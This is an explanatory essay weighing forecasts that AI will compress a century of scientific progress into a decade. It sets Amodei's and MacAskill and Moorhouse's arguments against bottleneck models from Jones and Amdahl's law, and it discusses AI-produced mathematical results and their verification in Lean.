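# Would faster AI-driven research speed up science? Limits from experiments, time and resources

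## The claim that AI will compress a century of science into a decade

"A century in a decade" is shorthand for the forecast that once artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do the thinking of the best scientists, ten years will bring the scientific and technological progress that would otherwise take a hundred. Several heads of AI companies hold some version of this view. Their critics, many of them in medicine and the drug industry, mostly accept that AI is useful to scientists but doubt it will speed up research that much, because so much of research consists of waiting for cells to grow, for patients to recover or fail to, and for regulators to reach a decision.

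### Amodei's prediction

Most of the argument concerns the version in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Dario Amodei published in October 2024. Amodei trained as a biophysicist and runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He predicted that in the 5 to 10 years after what he calls powerful AI exists, AI would let biology and medicine make the progress that human biologists would have made in the next 50 to 100 years. He called the result the "compressed 21st century" and extended the same reasoning to neuroscience. He offered all of this as an educated guess.

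Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can use everything a person can use at a computer, so it can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions. It can complete tasks that take days or weeks on its own, asking questions when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate problems or together. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* put it a year or two away if current trends held, so by his estimate the decade of faster progress has not yet begun.

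Amodei places his forecast between two views that he thinks are wrong. Some people expect a "Singularity", in which superior intelligence builds on itself and solves every scientific and practical problem within seconds or days. Amodei answers that even a country of geniuses would have to build hardware and run biological experiments, which takes time. Others think real-world data and social factors already limit the pace of progress, so better-than-human intelligence would add very little. Amodei takes this view seriously and says the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias have raised it, though he doubts that they fully believe it. But he says he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress.

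### Marginal returns to intelligence

To find the truth between these views, Amodei uses the economic idea of marginal returns, the extra output you get from one more unit of an input while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring pilots. Amodei suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period. Where it doesn't help much, something else is the limit. He lists five such limits and distinguishes their short-run effects from how intelligence might loosen them later.

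| Limiting factor | Why extra intelligence helps little at first | What might loosen it in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells, animals and machines run at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another | Methods that learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them | Building the bigger accelerator sooner |
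| Intrinsic complexity | In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so far more computing buys only a slightly longer forecast | No general remedy; in biology, better tools for measuring and intervening |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, trial requirements, habits and governments change slowly | Better-run clinical trials, or new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information costs a minimum of energy | Nothing |

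So Amodei expects the other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, and expects intelligence to provide more and more ways around them over time. This describes a general pattern but doesn't yield a number, so he turns to the history of biology for one.

He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. Most of these are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing or new kinds of microscope. He believes that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often, and he gives several reasons. A tiny number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took about another 25 years for anyone to realize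 it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects were often small and poorly funded. Most of the discoveries also do not depend on each other, so many teams can pursue them at once.

This evidence is suggestive, but it all comes from past successes. Scientists missed the very valuable connection behind CRISPR for decades, and nobody knows how many others remain to be found. Ten times the discoveries also doesn't necessarily mean ten times the progress. If big discoveries account for half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, a tenfold rise in big discoveries gives about five and a half times the progress. Amodei assumes that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries. That may be true over thirty years but much less true over five, since laboratories need time to learn to use new tools.

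In 2026 Amodei has kept the forecast and said more about what stands in its way. In July he told the health news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of progress per year, and he pointed to limits in the AI itself, in researchers' ability to use it and in the infrastructure around science, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. In November, the month Anthropic sold shares to the public, he predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer's To Be Cured In 10 Years?*. He also conceded that "all we have are early results", according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*. His timeline has barely moved, since in his 2024 essay he imagined these results 7 to 12 years out, a range that also ends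 in 2036.

### The broader claim, and the sceptics

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a wider claim, that advanced AI will probably fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They count inventions, feats of engineering, scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances as technological progress. As an illustration, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. The Manhattan Project then starts in October 1926, the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and people walk on the Moon in mid-1929. They expect this speed-up because total AI thinking is growing hundreds of times faster than total human thinking, a calculation that the next section works through.

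MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an uneven speed-up. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology would gain most, because reasoning and simulation can take them a long way. Particle physics and drug development would gain less, because their experiments are slow or expensive. This is in some tension with Amodei's forecast, because his leading example is medicine, which depends on drug development. Both forecasts could come true, since progress in the slower fields might still be very fast, but an argument for one doesn't necessarily support the other.

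Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called the timelines "complete BS". According to NDTV Profit, he said that an evaluation of around 50 AI companies and 10,000 compounds had found none that had independently produced a working drug. Other executives stress that laboratory work, animal tests, human trials and approval take up a significant part of the 10 to 12 years that a new drug needs, and that finding a promising molecule sooner removes none of these steps. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the cardiologist Eric Topol doubt that current systems understand biology, or cause and effect, well enough to deliver major breakthroughs regularly. Leiden's count and the doubts of Marcus and Topol concern existing AI, while Amodei's forecast concerns a stronger kind, so they don't refute the forecast, though it remains unsupported. The objection about trials is harder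 to answer, because even a perfect molecule would face the same delays unless the trials themselves can change.

### Thinking and waiting in one project

Whether the sceptics are right depends on how scientists spend their time. A research team chooses a question, designs and runs a test, analyses the result and uses it to choose the next question. For example, a laboratory might want a drug that blocks a protein that a certain liver tumour needs to grow.

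1. The team reads the published work and settles on the protein. This is thinking.
2. Chemists design a few dozen molecules that might stick to it. This is thinking too.
3. They make the molecules or order them from a supplier. This is mostly waiting, on chemical reactions and deliveries.
4. They grow tumour cells, add the molecules and watch what happens. This is waiting. Amodei says such steps can take days or even weeks, with no obvious way to hurry them.
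5. They work out which molecules killed the tumour cells, which harmed healthy ones and why the rest did nothing. This is thinking, and it usually sends the team back to step 2 for another round.
6. After enough rounds the best molecule goes into mice. This is waiting, for months or longer.
7. If the mice do well, the team tests the drug in people. This is waiting on a different scale: OpenAI gives an average of nearly 7.5 years for clinical trials.

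The thinking steps in research can take a lot of time. Fortune (2026) reported that the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, two American research organisations, are using Claude agents for analysis, annotation and coordination, tasks that can stretch projects into years. This account came from an Anthropic manager and an Allen Institute executive, who both have some stake in the matter, but few people who have worked in a laboratory would find it surprising, because a backlog of unanalysed data is a common reason for a project to stall.

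The list above combines two kinds of waiting. Biology sets some delays, such as the time cells take to divide. Others, such as waiting for a supplier's delivery, a turn on the microscope or a committee meeting, depend on how people have organised the work, and people or AI systems could organise it differently. Clinical trials involve both, since part of those 7.5 years goes on watching patients and part on finding them.

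The share of research time spent waiting on the physical world is quite different in other fields. Mathematicians do almost no such waiting, which is partly why AI could settle famous open problems in mathematics during 2026. In a study of how a school programme affects adult earnings, nearly all the time is spent waiting for the pupils to grow up and start earning.

### Serial and parallel work

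Waiting delays a project more when its steps are serial, meaning each needs the results of the one before, than when they can run in parallel. In the liver project, a laboratory with enough space can test forty molecules in parallel in the time it takes to test one. Designing the second batch of molecules is serial because it depends on the results from the first. If the project needs eight rounds with six weeks of waiting in each, the waiting adds up to 48 weeks, whether one chemist or a million copies of an AI analyze the results.

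A laboratory can sometimes save time by running experiments in parallel instead of in sequence, but this uses more of its capacity. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row, each with two possible results, and each result determines the next experiment. To avoid waiting, a team could run at once every experiment that might be needed. That would take 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 experiments instead of ten, and 1,013 of them would be unnecessary. Even this is impossible when a later step needs something that an earlier step produces. For example, nobody can give mice an improved molecule before cell tests have shown what to improve. Where laboratory capacity is short, a million extra thinkers don't help much with this.

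Better thinking can also shorten the chain by getting more out of each round, so that the project needs fewer rounds. Amodei allows for this, but he supposes that some minimum number of rounds is unavoidable, because researchers learn things from experiments that nobody could have deduced.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, although both are speed-ups of a hundredfold or more. The first leaves several years for the unavoidable delays, with an enormous number of projects running side by side, whereas the second requires a long chain of experiments, instruments and buildings to go right first time. He therefore thinks there is a minimum time that a project can take, but he puts no comparable limit on how many projects can run at once. Critics who point to scarce patients, animals and laboratories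 are in effect arguing that the number of projects is limited too.

### What "speeding up science" can mean

People on both sides of this argument often fail to address each other's points because they are measuring different things. The following sections discuss three of these measures separately.

AI might produce more candidate results, meaning proposed proofs, molecules or explanations that nobody has yet checked. Evidence of a speed-up is easiest to find here. In July 2021 the AI company DeepMind released predicted shapes for every protein in the human body, whereas human researchers had needed about 50 years to work out half of them, according to Transformer. These shapes, and any molecules expected to stick to them, remain predictions until someone checks them.

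AI might also raise the number of validated results, those that a check or a test has supported, but some results are much harder to validate than others. A computer can check a formal proof, while testing whether a drug prevents strokes takes thousands of people and several years. More candidates may even make things worse for a while if testing capacity does not grow. Amodei himself expects AI to send many more drug candidates into an approval process that typically takes 7 to 8 years, and thinks that without reform they will "jam or overload" it.

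Finally, AI might bring more technology into use. Amodei says regulation or misplaced fear has held back technologies that work, such as nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. He thinks medicine does better, because people generally get a drug once it exists.

Amodei's forecast moves between these meanings. The tenfold rate applies to discoveries, which are somewhere between candidates and validated results. "Relics of the past" refers to treatments in use nearly everywhere, since a disease doesn't become a relic while a large share of patients go untreated. Even a single prediction can involve more than one meaning. He says the human lifespan might double within 5 to 10 years, but adds in a footnote that, if it did, we might not know it yet.

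## How much faster the whole goes when thinking becomes cheap

Suppose a laboratory project lasts twelve months, with four spent thinking and eight spent waiting for cells, mice and deliveries. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 8.4 months, so it runs 1.43 times as fast. If AI does the thinking instantly, the project still takes eight months and runs 1.5 times as fast. Most of the possible gain comes from the first tenfold improvement.

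This is Amdahl's law. The computer designer Gene Amdahl put it forward in 1967 to show how little a program gains from extra processors that speed up only part of its work. If thinking takes up a share t of a project's time and AI makes it k times faster, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − t + t ÷ k)

The speed-up never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − t), however large k becomes. Doing a century of research in a decade would be a tenfold speed-up, so by this formula thinking would have to take up at least 90% of current research time. Mathematics may meet that condition, but in the twelve-month project thinking takes up 33% of the time.

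### Jones's model of research tasks

Amdahl's law treats a project as a fixed list of steps, but if analysis became nearly free, a laboratory would spend the money it saved on something else, probably more experiments. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, allows for this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He models research in any field as a set of tasks and assumes that a laboratory divides a fixed budget among them to make progress as fast as it can. In his model, people can do every task and machines can do some of them, and the laboratory uses a machine wherever it gets more done per dollar than a person would. Jones counts AI as a machine, along with microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators.

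In this model, the effect of AI depends on how many of the tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how well plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. Jones measures this last feature with the substitution parameter, θ. If r is the amount done at each task, then

progress is proportional to (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

To see what θ does, suppose two tasks are equally important and AI gets 100 times as much done at one while the other stays as it was. At θ = 1 the formula is the ordinary average, and progress rises about 50-fold. At θ = 0 it becomes the geometric average, and progress rises tenfold. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic average, and progress doesn't quite double. As θ falls towards minus infinity, only the scarcer task counts, and the gain shrinks towards zero. Amdahl's law is the case θ = −1, because the times of successive steps add up.

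Jones mostly works with θ = −1. In official figures for the United States and other rich countries, about two thirds of research spending goes on labour, so he assigns the other third to machines. If machines became infinitely good at everything they now do, and people kept all their present tasks, research would speed up 2.25 times. But much of that third pays for buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot replace. If AI accounts for only half of that third, the speed-up is 1.44 times. Jones gets large speed-ups only when machines also take over work that people do now. Research speeds up 4 times if they take over 25% of human tasks, and 225 times if they take over 90%.

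### Moving the money

The 2.25 is larger than the 1.5 that Amdahl's law gives when AI removes a third of the work, because the laboratory moves money to the tasks people still do. Suppose it spends $1 million a year on machines and $2 million on people, and the machines become infinitely good, so their tasks cost next to nothing. If the people carry on as before, progress speeds up 1.5 times, as in Amdahl's law. But the laboratory can now spend the spare $1 million on the human tasks. That gets 1.5 times as much of each done, which speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5, for a total of 2.25. Each of Jones's other limits at θ = −1 is also the square of the Amdahl figure, for the same reason.

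| What infinitely good machines do | Share of today's spending that goes on everything else | Speed-up if the freed money stays unspent | Speed-up if the laboratory moves it to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| All of today's machine tasks | 2/3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| All of today's machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| All of today's machine tasks and 50% of human tasks | 1/3 | 3 | 9 |
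| All of today's machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 15 | 225 |
| Half of today's machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 7/30 | 4.3 | 18 |

The figure of 225 depends on generous assumptions. It requires every microscope and particle accelerator to become infinitely productive along with the AI. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks and the instruments stay as they are, the figure falls to 18. The 225 also requires the laboratory to spend fifteen times as much on the remaining human tasks and to get fifteen times as much work for it at today's wages. One laboratory might manage that, but if every laboratory tried it at once, wages would rise. Jones justifies fixed prices by noting that research is only about 3% of the economy. That is reasonable for computers and electricity, but less so for skilled laboratory workers, since they are already in research.

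The money saved cannot shorten the time biological processes take. It can fund more projects in parallel, which counts as progress in Jones's model because he measures progress per dollar. But for someone who wants a particular drug, the speed-up is closer to the Amdahl column than to Jones's.

Jones defines "transformative" AI as AI that speeds progress up tenfold, which is equivalent to a century of progress in a decade. At θ = −1, AI can reach this only by taking over about half of all human research tasks, however intelligent it is. So the millions of fast geniuses in Amodei's definition of powerful AI would not bring a century of progress in a decade if more than half of human research tasks have to happen away from a computer. Just beyond the threshold, AI can be much less intelligent if it takes over more tasks. If it takes over 60% of them, it needs to be about 100 times as productive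 as today's research machines; if it takes over 80%, ten times is enough. At θ = −½ the threshold falls to about 30%, so the result depends heavily on this parameter.

A speed-up far smaller than tenfold would still change a great deal. Jones calculates that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times higher than today.

### Evidence that bottlenecks are strong

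Jones takes θ = −1 from a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technological fields from how results varied with the people who did the work. It was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one. So when a brilliant researcher works with a mediocre one, the result is closer to what the mediocre one would produce.

Jones mentions in a footnote that this study varied the people and not the machines, and says the same principles apply. That is a big assumption. A weak co-author may drag a paper down badly, but that is little evidence of whether better analysis can make up for a missing mouse experiment. Analysis and experiments might be easier or harder to substitute for each other than two colleagues are.

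Jones also draws on history, arguing that researchers have already had machines that are almost infinitely better than people at important tasks. The matrix calculation behind one large statistical regression would take him a lifetime by hand, and a computer does it in a minute. Yet economics, which relies heavily on statistical work, has not progressed dramatically faster since statistical software arrived. In an April 2026 talk, transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), he said that bottlenecks limit the gains from even near-infinite improvements. He gave the example of telescopes and microscopes, which vastly improved human eyesight, although astronomers still puzzle over dark matter and doctors still cannot cure many diseases.

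These examples are persuasive about infinities but give no value for θ, and Jones admits that he doesn't know how to measure the rate of progress in economics. What he describes could also be explained by easy discoveries going first. Better tools might be making researchers far more productive while the remaining problems get harder at the same pace, so that from outside the field the tools would appear to have hardly mattered. The history of separate tools is also weak evidence about a machine that could take over many tasks at once, and breadth matters far more than depth in Jones's own model.

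He suggests measuring θ directly by varying how much effort goes into different steps of a benchmark and seeing how the overall result changes. One such benchmark, PaperBench, breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 steps that can be graded separately. This method would work well for research done on computers, but it would be much slower for drug development, where the steps themselves take months.

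### The idea production function

MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a century of progress in a decade by a different route, starting with how fast the supply of AI thinking is growing. In early 2025 they estimated that bigger training runs and better algorithms were together improving AI more than tenfold a year, and that AI companies could use this to run a model of fixed ability with about a tenth of the computing power each year. The computing power available for running AI was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two, they got 25-fold annual growth in the number of AI researchers. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year at most, so AI thinking was growing roughly 600 times faster (2,400% against 4%).

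Such growth matters little while AI does only a small share of the world's research thinking, so MacAskill and Moorhouse begin their ten-year scenarios when AI does as much of it as people do. In the conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing for lack of electricity, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold over the decade.

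To turn effort into progress, they use an idea production function, a formula that economists use to relate the growth of technology to research:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 0.75, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress about 1.7 times. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. They set it at 2.4, so once technology has doubled, the same researchers make progress at less than a fifth of the old rate.

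Both values come from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose 2020 paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* is the main evidence that research needs ever more effort to keep up the same pace. They estimated that the effective number of researchers had grown about 20-fold since 1930 while technology kept improving at a roughly constant rate. Bloom and colleagues take this to mean that ideas are getting harder to find, but an economist who puts more weight on how people use ideas might read it differently. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* says the large increase in researchers complicates the view that more researchers mean more growth, and stresses the barriers to putting ideas into practice.

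With these values MacAskill and Moorhouse work out how much more research effort a century in a decade would need.

1. On the usual path, effort grows 4% a year and technology improves 1.25% a year.
2. To make progress ten times faster straight away, effort has to jump by 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times.
3. Technology then improves 12.5% a year, so ideas get harder to find ten times as quickly. To hold the pace, effort has to grow 40% a year.
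4. Ten years of 40% growth multiplies effort by about 29.
5. 21.5 × 29 is a little over 600.

If effort climbs steadily instead of jumping at the start, they find that it has to double roughly every year, or grow about 1,000-fold over the decade. Their conservative scenario has effort growing ten-million-fold, which under the formula gives more than 300 years of progress in ten.

### Experiments in the formula

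The calculation so far treats research as pure thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that research also takes experiments, physical labour and equipment, and in their footnotes they account for these in two ways that give very different results.

In the milder one, they split research effort into cognitive work, C, and physical inputs, P:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 comes from labour's share of American research spending. If P doesn't grow at all, cognitive work has to increase by a further factor of 3.7 at the start, and then grow about 43% faster than before. By the method above, that is a roughly 7,400-fold increase over the decade. They allow for 10,000, which is still only a thousandth of ten million.

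The harsher treatment assumes that a growing number of researchers would do the parallel work first, then have less and less useful work to do while they waited for serial experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore let progress rise with the logarithm of research effort, so that every tenfold increase in researchers adds about 2.6 percentage points of growth a year. Ten million times the effort then gives growth of 19.6% a year, above the roughly 15% needed for a century of progress in a decade. But this variant leaves out the effect of ideas becoming harder to find, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear", especially once that effect is included. This deserves more than a footnote, because it is a fairly natural way to model serial experiments and it reduces a margin of several orders of magnitude to about a third.

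In the main text they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, and they give three replies to the objection that experiments will delay everything.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that overall progress is an average over fields, so the slowest field does not determine the overall rate. Medicine and particle physics could make no progress while mathematics, computer science and computational biology produced a century's worth of advances. Fields that depend on experiments could also advance their theory, reanalyze old data and simulate some of what they now test. Jones disagrees about the average. He thinks the economy has a second set of bottlenecks above those in each research process, because people need food, housing, health care and transport together and cannot make up for a shortage of one with a surplus of another. In his talk he said that computers had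 become about 10^17 times more productive over fifty years while productivity in the whole economy had roughly tripled. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument works if progress means the sum of what people know, but less well if it means how people live. They acknowledge in a note that a sector can shrink as it becomes more productive.

They next reply that if experiments were scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of thinking on choosing and designing them, and analysing every result in great detail. High returns would also draw money, people and eventually robots into running more experiments. This reply seems to me the most important of the three, because they are claiming that thinking can replace some of the physical work. If one well-chosen experiment replaces five, physical work becomes a smaller share of research and the bottleneck shrinks. How far this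 can go varies between sciences.

The remaining reply is that AI researchers would have special advantages. They could train for the equivalent of a million years on one branch of mathematics, master many fields at once, and work on a single problem for thousands of lifetimes. These advantages all improve the quality of thinking, but in Jones's model even infinitely good thinking runs into a limit, so they do little to answer the objection about experiments.

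### One increase in thinking, two answers

Suppose cognitive work makes up 70% of research inputs and suddenly increases ten-million-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula for cognitive and physical inputs gives an initial speed-up of (10^7)^(0.7 × 0.75), or about 4,700. Jones's formula, at θ = −1, gives about 11, and even unlimited cognitive work would raise that only to (1 ÷ 0.3)², or 11.1.

Even this favors Jones's side of the comparison, because it lets laboratories move their savings into physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse hold physical inputs fixed, and if we do the same here, the speed-up at θ = −1 is only 3.3.

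An 11-fold speedup would bring a century of progress in a decade if it lasted, but it applies only on the first day. After that, ideas get harder to find much faster than usual, and extra thinking can't compensate because its effect has already reached its limit. If the other inputs grow at their normal rate and β is 2.4, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, the decade brings a little over 50 years of progress. That is more than five times the normal pace, but about half of what the claim requires.

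The gap between 4,700 and 11 comes almost entirely from how easily one input can replace another in each model. MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply C^0.7 by P^0.3, which sets θ = 0, so enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments and the speedup has no ceiling. Jones sets θ = −1, which does impose a ceiling. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise attributes most of the difference between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to the weight economists give to weak links, meaning tasks whose scarcity holds back the whole.

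Recent work has not settled which value of θ is right for science. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) use a value for the whole economy that corresponds to θ ≈ −2.3, which implies stronger bottlenecks than Benjamin Jones's value. Jones and Tonetti take theirs from studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines, and they apply it to research without estimating it there. One of the studies they cite implies a θ as high as about −0.4 for manufacturing. In April 2026 Benjamin Jones was still relying on the 2019 study of people.

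The table shows the most that free thinking could do under each value, if thinking is 70% of research spending.

| θ | Where the value comes from | Limit if physical inputs stay fixed | Limit if laboratories move the freed money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The formula that MacAskill and Moorhouse use | None | None |
| −0.4 | Workers and machines in manufacturing | 17 | 55 |
| −1 | Teams of researchers | 3.3 | 11 |
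| −2.3 | The whole economy, in Jones and Tonetti | 1.7 | 5.6 |

If we don't know which of these rows is right, the size of the speed-up is very uncertain. Better measurement might help less than we would hope. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply to a forecast of fast growth from AI, argues that measuring substitution in the economy as it stands cannot show whether a bottleneck exists. No research laboratory has yet had enough spare thinking to find out where more of it stops helping.

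The choice also affects growth over decades. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines gradually take over tasks in ordinary production and in research, so new ideas lead to more automation, which leads to more ideas. If machines keep improving at the rate they have in American business since 1950, economic growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The model is no longer meaningful when income becomes infinite, but the contrast shows how much depends on automating the last few tasks. In the model, infinitely good machines at 95% of tasks would raise output only about 3.6-fold.

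Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes this forecast. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, and attributes the disagreement to different views of how many tasks AI will be able to do. That explanation of the dispute seems right to me. θ matters a great deal if AI can do only computer work, but little if it can do nearly everything, because few scarce tasks are then left.

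### Is research where AI matters most?

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of the research institute Epoch AI argue that AI will affect the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs, and that faster research will be a minor part of that effect.

They start from American output per hour of work, which grew about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. By official estimates, research by private firms accounts for 0.2 percentage points of that, and adding public research raises the figure to about 0.4, or a fifth of the total. Investment in machines and buildings accounts for around half, and better management, practice and the spread of know-how for much of the rest. The country also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. So someone who wanted to raise output would automate ordinary work first.

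Their other argument is more directly about the speed of science. They judged that AI could do only 6 of the 14 tasks on the official list for medical scientists by abstract reasoning alone. Those 6 included just one of the five most important tasks. The others included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes. They conclude that by the time AI can do a researcher's whole job, it will already have taken over much of the rest of the economy, and that it will speed up science largely by building the things that experiments need.

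Erdil and Barnett partly acknowledge a weakness in the productivity argument. Research has benefits that the firms paying for it never capture, and official figures may miss many of them. A cure for Alzheimer's disease, for example, would be worth far more to patients than it would add to output per hour. Discovery could be fast even if it contributed little to economic growth, so Erdil and Barnett may be right about where most of the money will come from while Amodei is right about medicine.

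The list of tasks is harder to dismiss, though some of its labels look too cautious. It classes "plan and direct studies" as beyond abstract reasoning. That may be true, but Amodei's powerful AI can also use a computer for weeks and give people instructions, so it could probably plan and direct studies, as well as develop methods, study physiology and investigate the causes of disease. AI could then do 10 of the 14 tasks, which would leave people to handle toxic materials, prepare samples, run the instruments and evaluate the effects of drugs.

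Jones's formula gives a rough estimate of the speedup. Suppose every task on the list costs the same, people account for two thirds of spending, AI becomes infinitely good at the tasks it takes over, and the instruments stay as they are. At θ = −1, medical research would go about twice as fast if AI took over 6 of the 14 tasks, and about 3.6 times as fast if it took over 10. A tenfold speedup would require AI to take over all 14 tasks and some of the instruments' work.

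## Research that runs entirely on computers: mathematics, software and AI itself

Proving a theorem involves almost no laboratory work. The problem, the proposed answer and the decisive check can all exist as text on a computer, so the result of one attempt can feed straight into the next. Nathan DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, gives this as the reason mathematics and algorithm design are speeding up before other sciences.

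In Google DeepMind's FunSearch, an early example, a language model wrote short programs, another program scored their output, and the model then tried to improve on the best ones. This produced the largest improvement in 20 years to a bound for the cap set problem, which asks how many points can be picked from a certain kind of grid without any three falling on a line. A later system, AlphaEvolve, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, where the best method for 56 years needed 49. Neither system needed a theory of why an answer worked, because a scoring program could check whether it did.

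The degree–diameter problem shows how quickly records can be broken in a field like this. It asks for the largest network in which no node has more than a given number of links and every node can reach every other within a given number of steps. With three links and two steps, the largest network has ten nodes: one node, its three neighbours, and two more beyond each neighbour. For most larger values nobody knows the answer, so mathematicians keep a public table of the largest network found so far for 126 combinations of links and steps. DeBardeleben counted 192 new records in the table's log for 2026 up to 7 October, spread over 80 of the 126 combinations. That is an average of 2.4 records for each combination that changed, so many of the new records had already been beaten by October.

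The log for earlier years is incomplete, and DeBardeleben claims only that the rise coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted search, not that AI caused it. A new record may also beat the old one only slightly. But these results are validated, unlike a promising molecule, because a program can check each network exactly.

### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, all written by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 open problems. The manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. So 372 is the better count of results, or roughly one for every eleven problems.

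OpenAI said each result took, on average, the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and nearly all the results came from one AI agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. At that rate, the 372 families took about 1,100 hours, which a single agent could complete in seven weeks. The average covers only the problems on which the model made progress, so the effort per result is higher when failed attempts are included.

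A harder problem can use far more thinking. In September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for the flow of a liquid, can break down in finite time. As many as 10,000 agents worked on the proof, which took about 88 hours to find. If all of them worked throughout, they did about a century of uninterrupted thinking in less than four days. No laboratory project could use thinking at that rate, because it would soon have to wait for experimental results.

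The day after releasing the October manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, and corrected fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Those 17 are a little over 2% of the total. About 42% of the main results came with code that lets a computer check the proof, so the remaining errors are most likely in the other 58%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

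Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which would help in forecasting progress. If the unsolved problems are much like the solved ones, more computing power or a slightly better model may solve many of them. If they share some feature, such as needing a concept that nobody has invented yet, the present pace may not last.

### What now queues behind the proofs

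When one model can produce hundreds of proofs, they still have to be checked. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language in which a mathematician can write out a proof so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check each step against basic rules of logic. No researcher can personally check every result they rely on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this problem a "trust bottleneck", which Lean eases.

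Formalising a proof, which here means translating it into Lean code, used to be very slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had planned to spend five years formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In 2026 AI did it in 11 days, Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura told Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. After its 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's model needed only another 17 to formalise and verify the proof, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Agents at the company Axiom Math have translated the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, describes this as filling one of the biggest gaps in formalised mathematics. Anyone who formalises new work in that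 area can now build on it. The backlog of unformalised proofs from October is therefore probably temporary.

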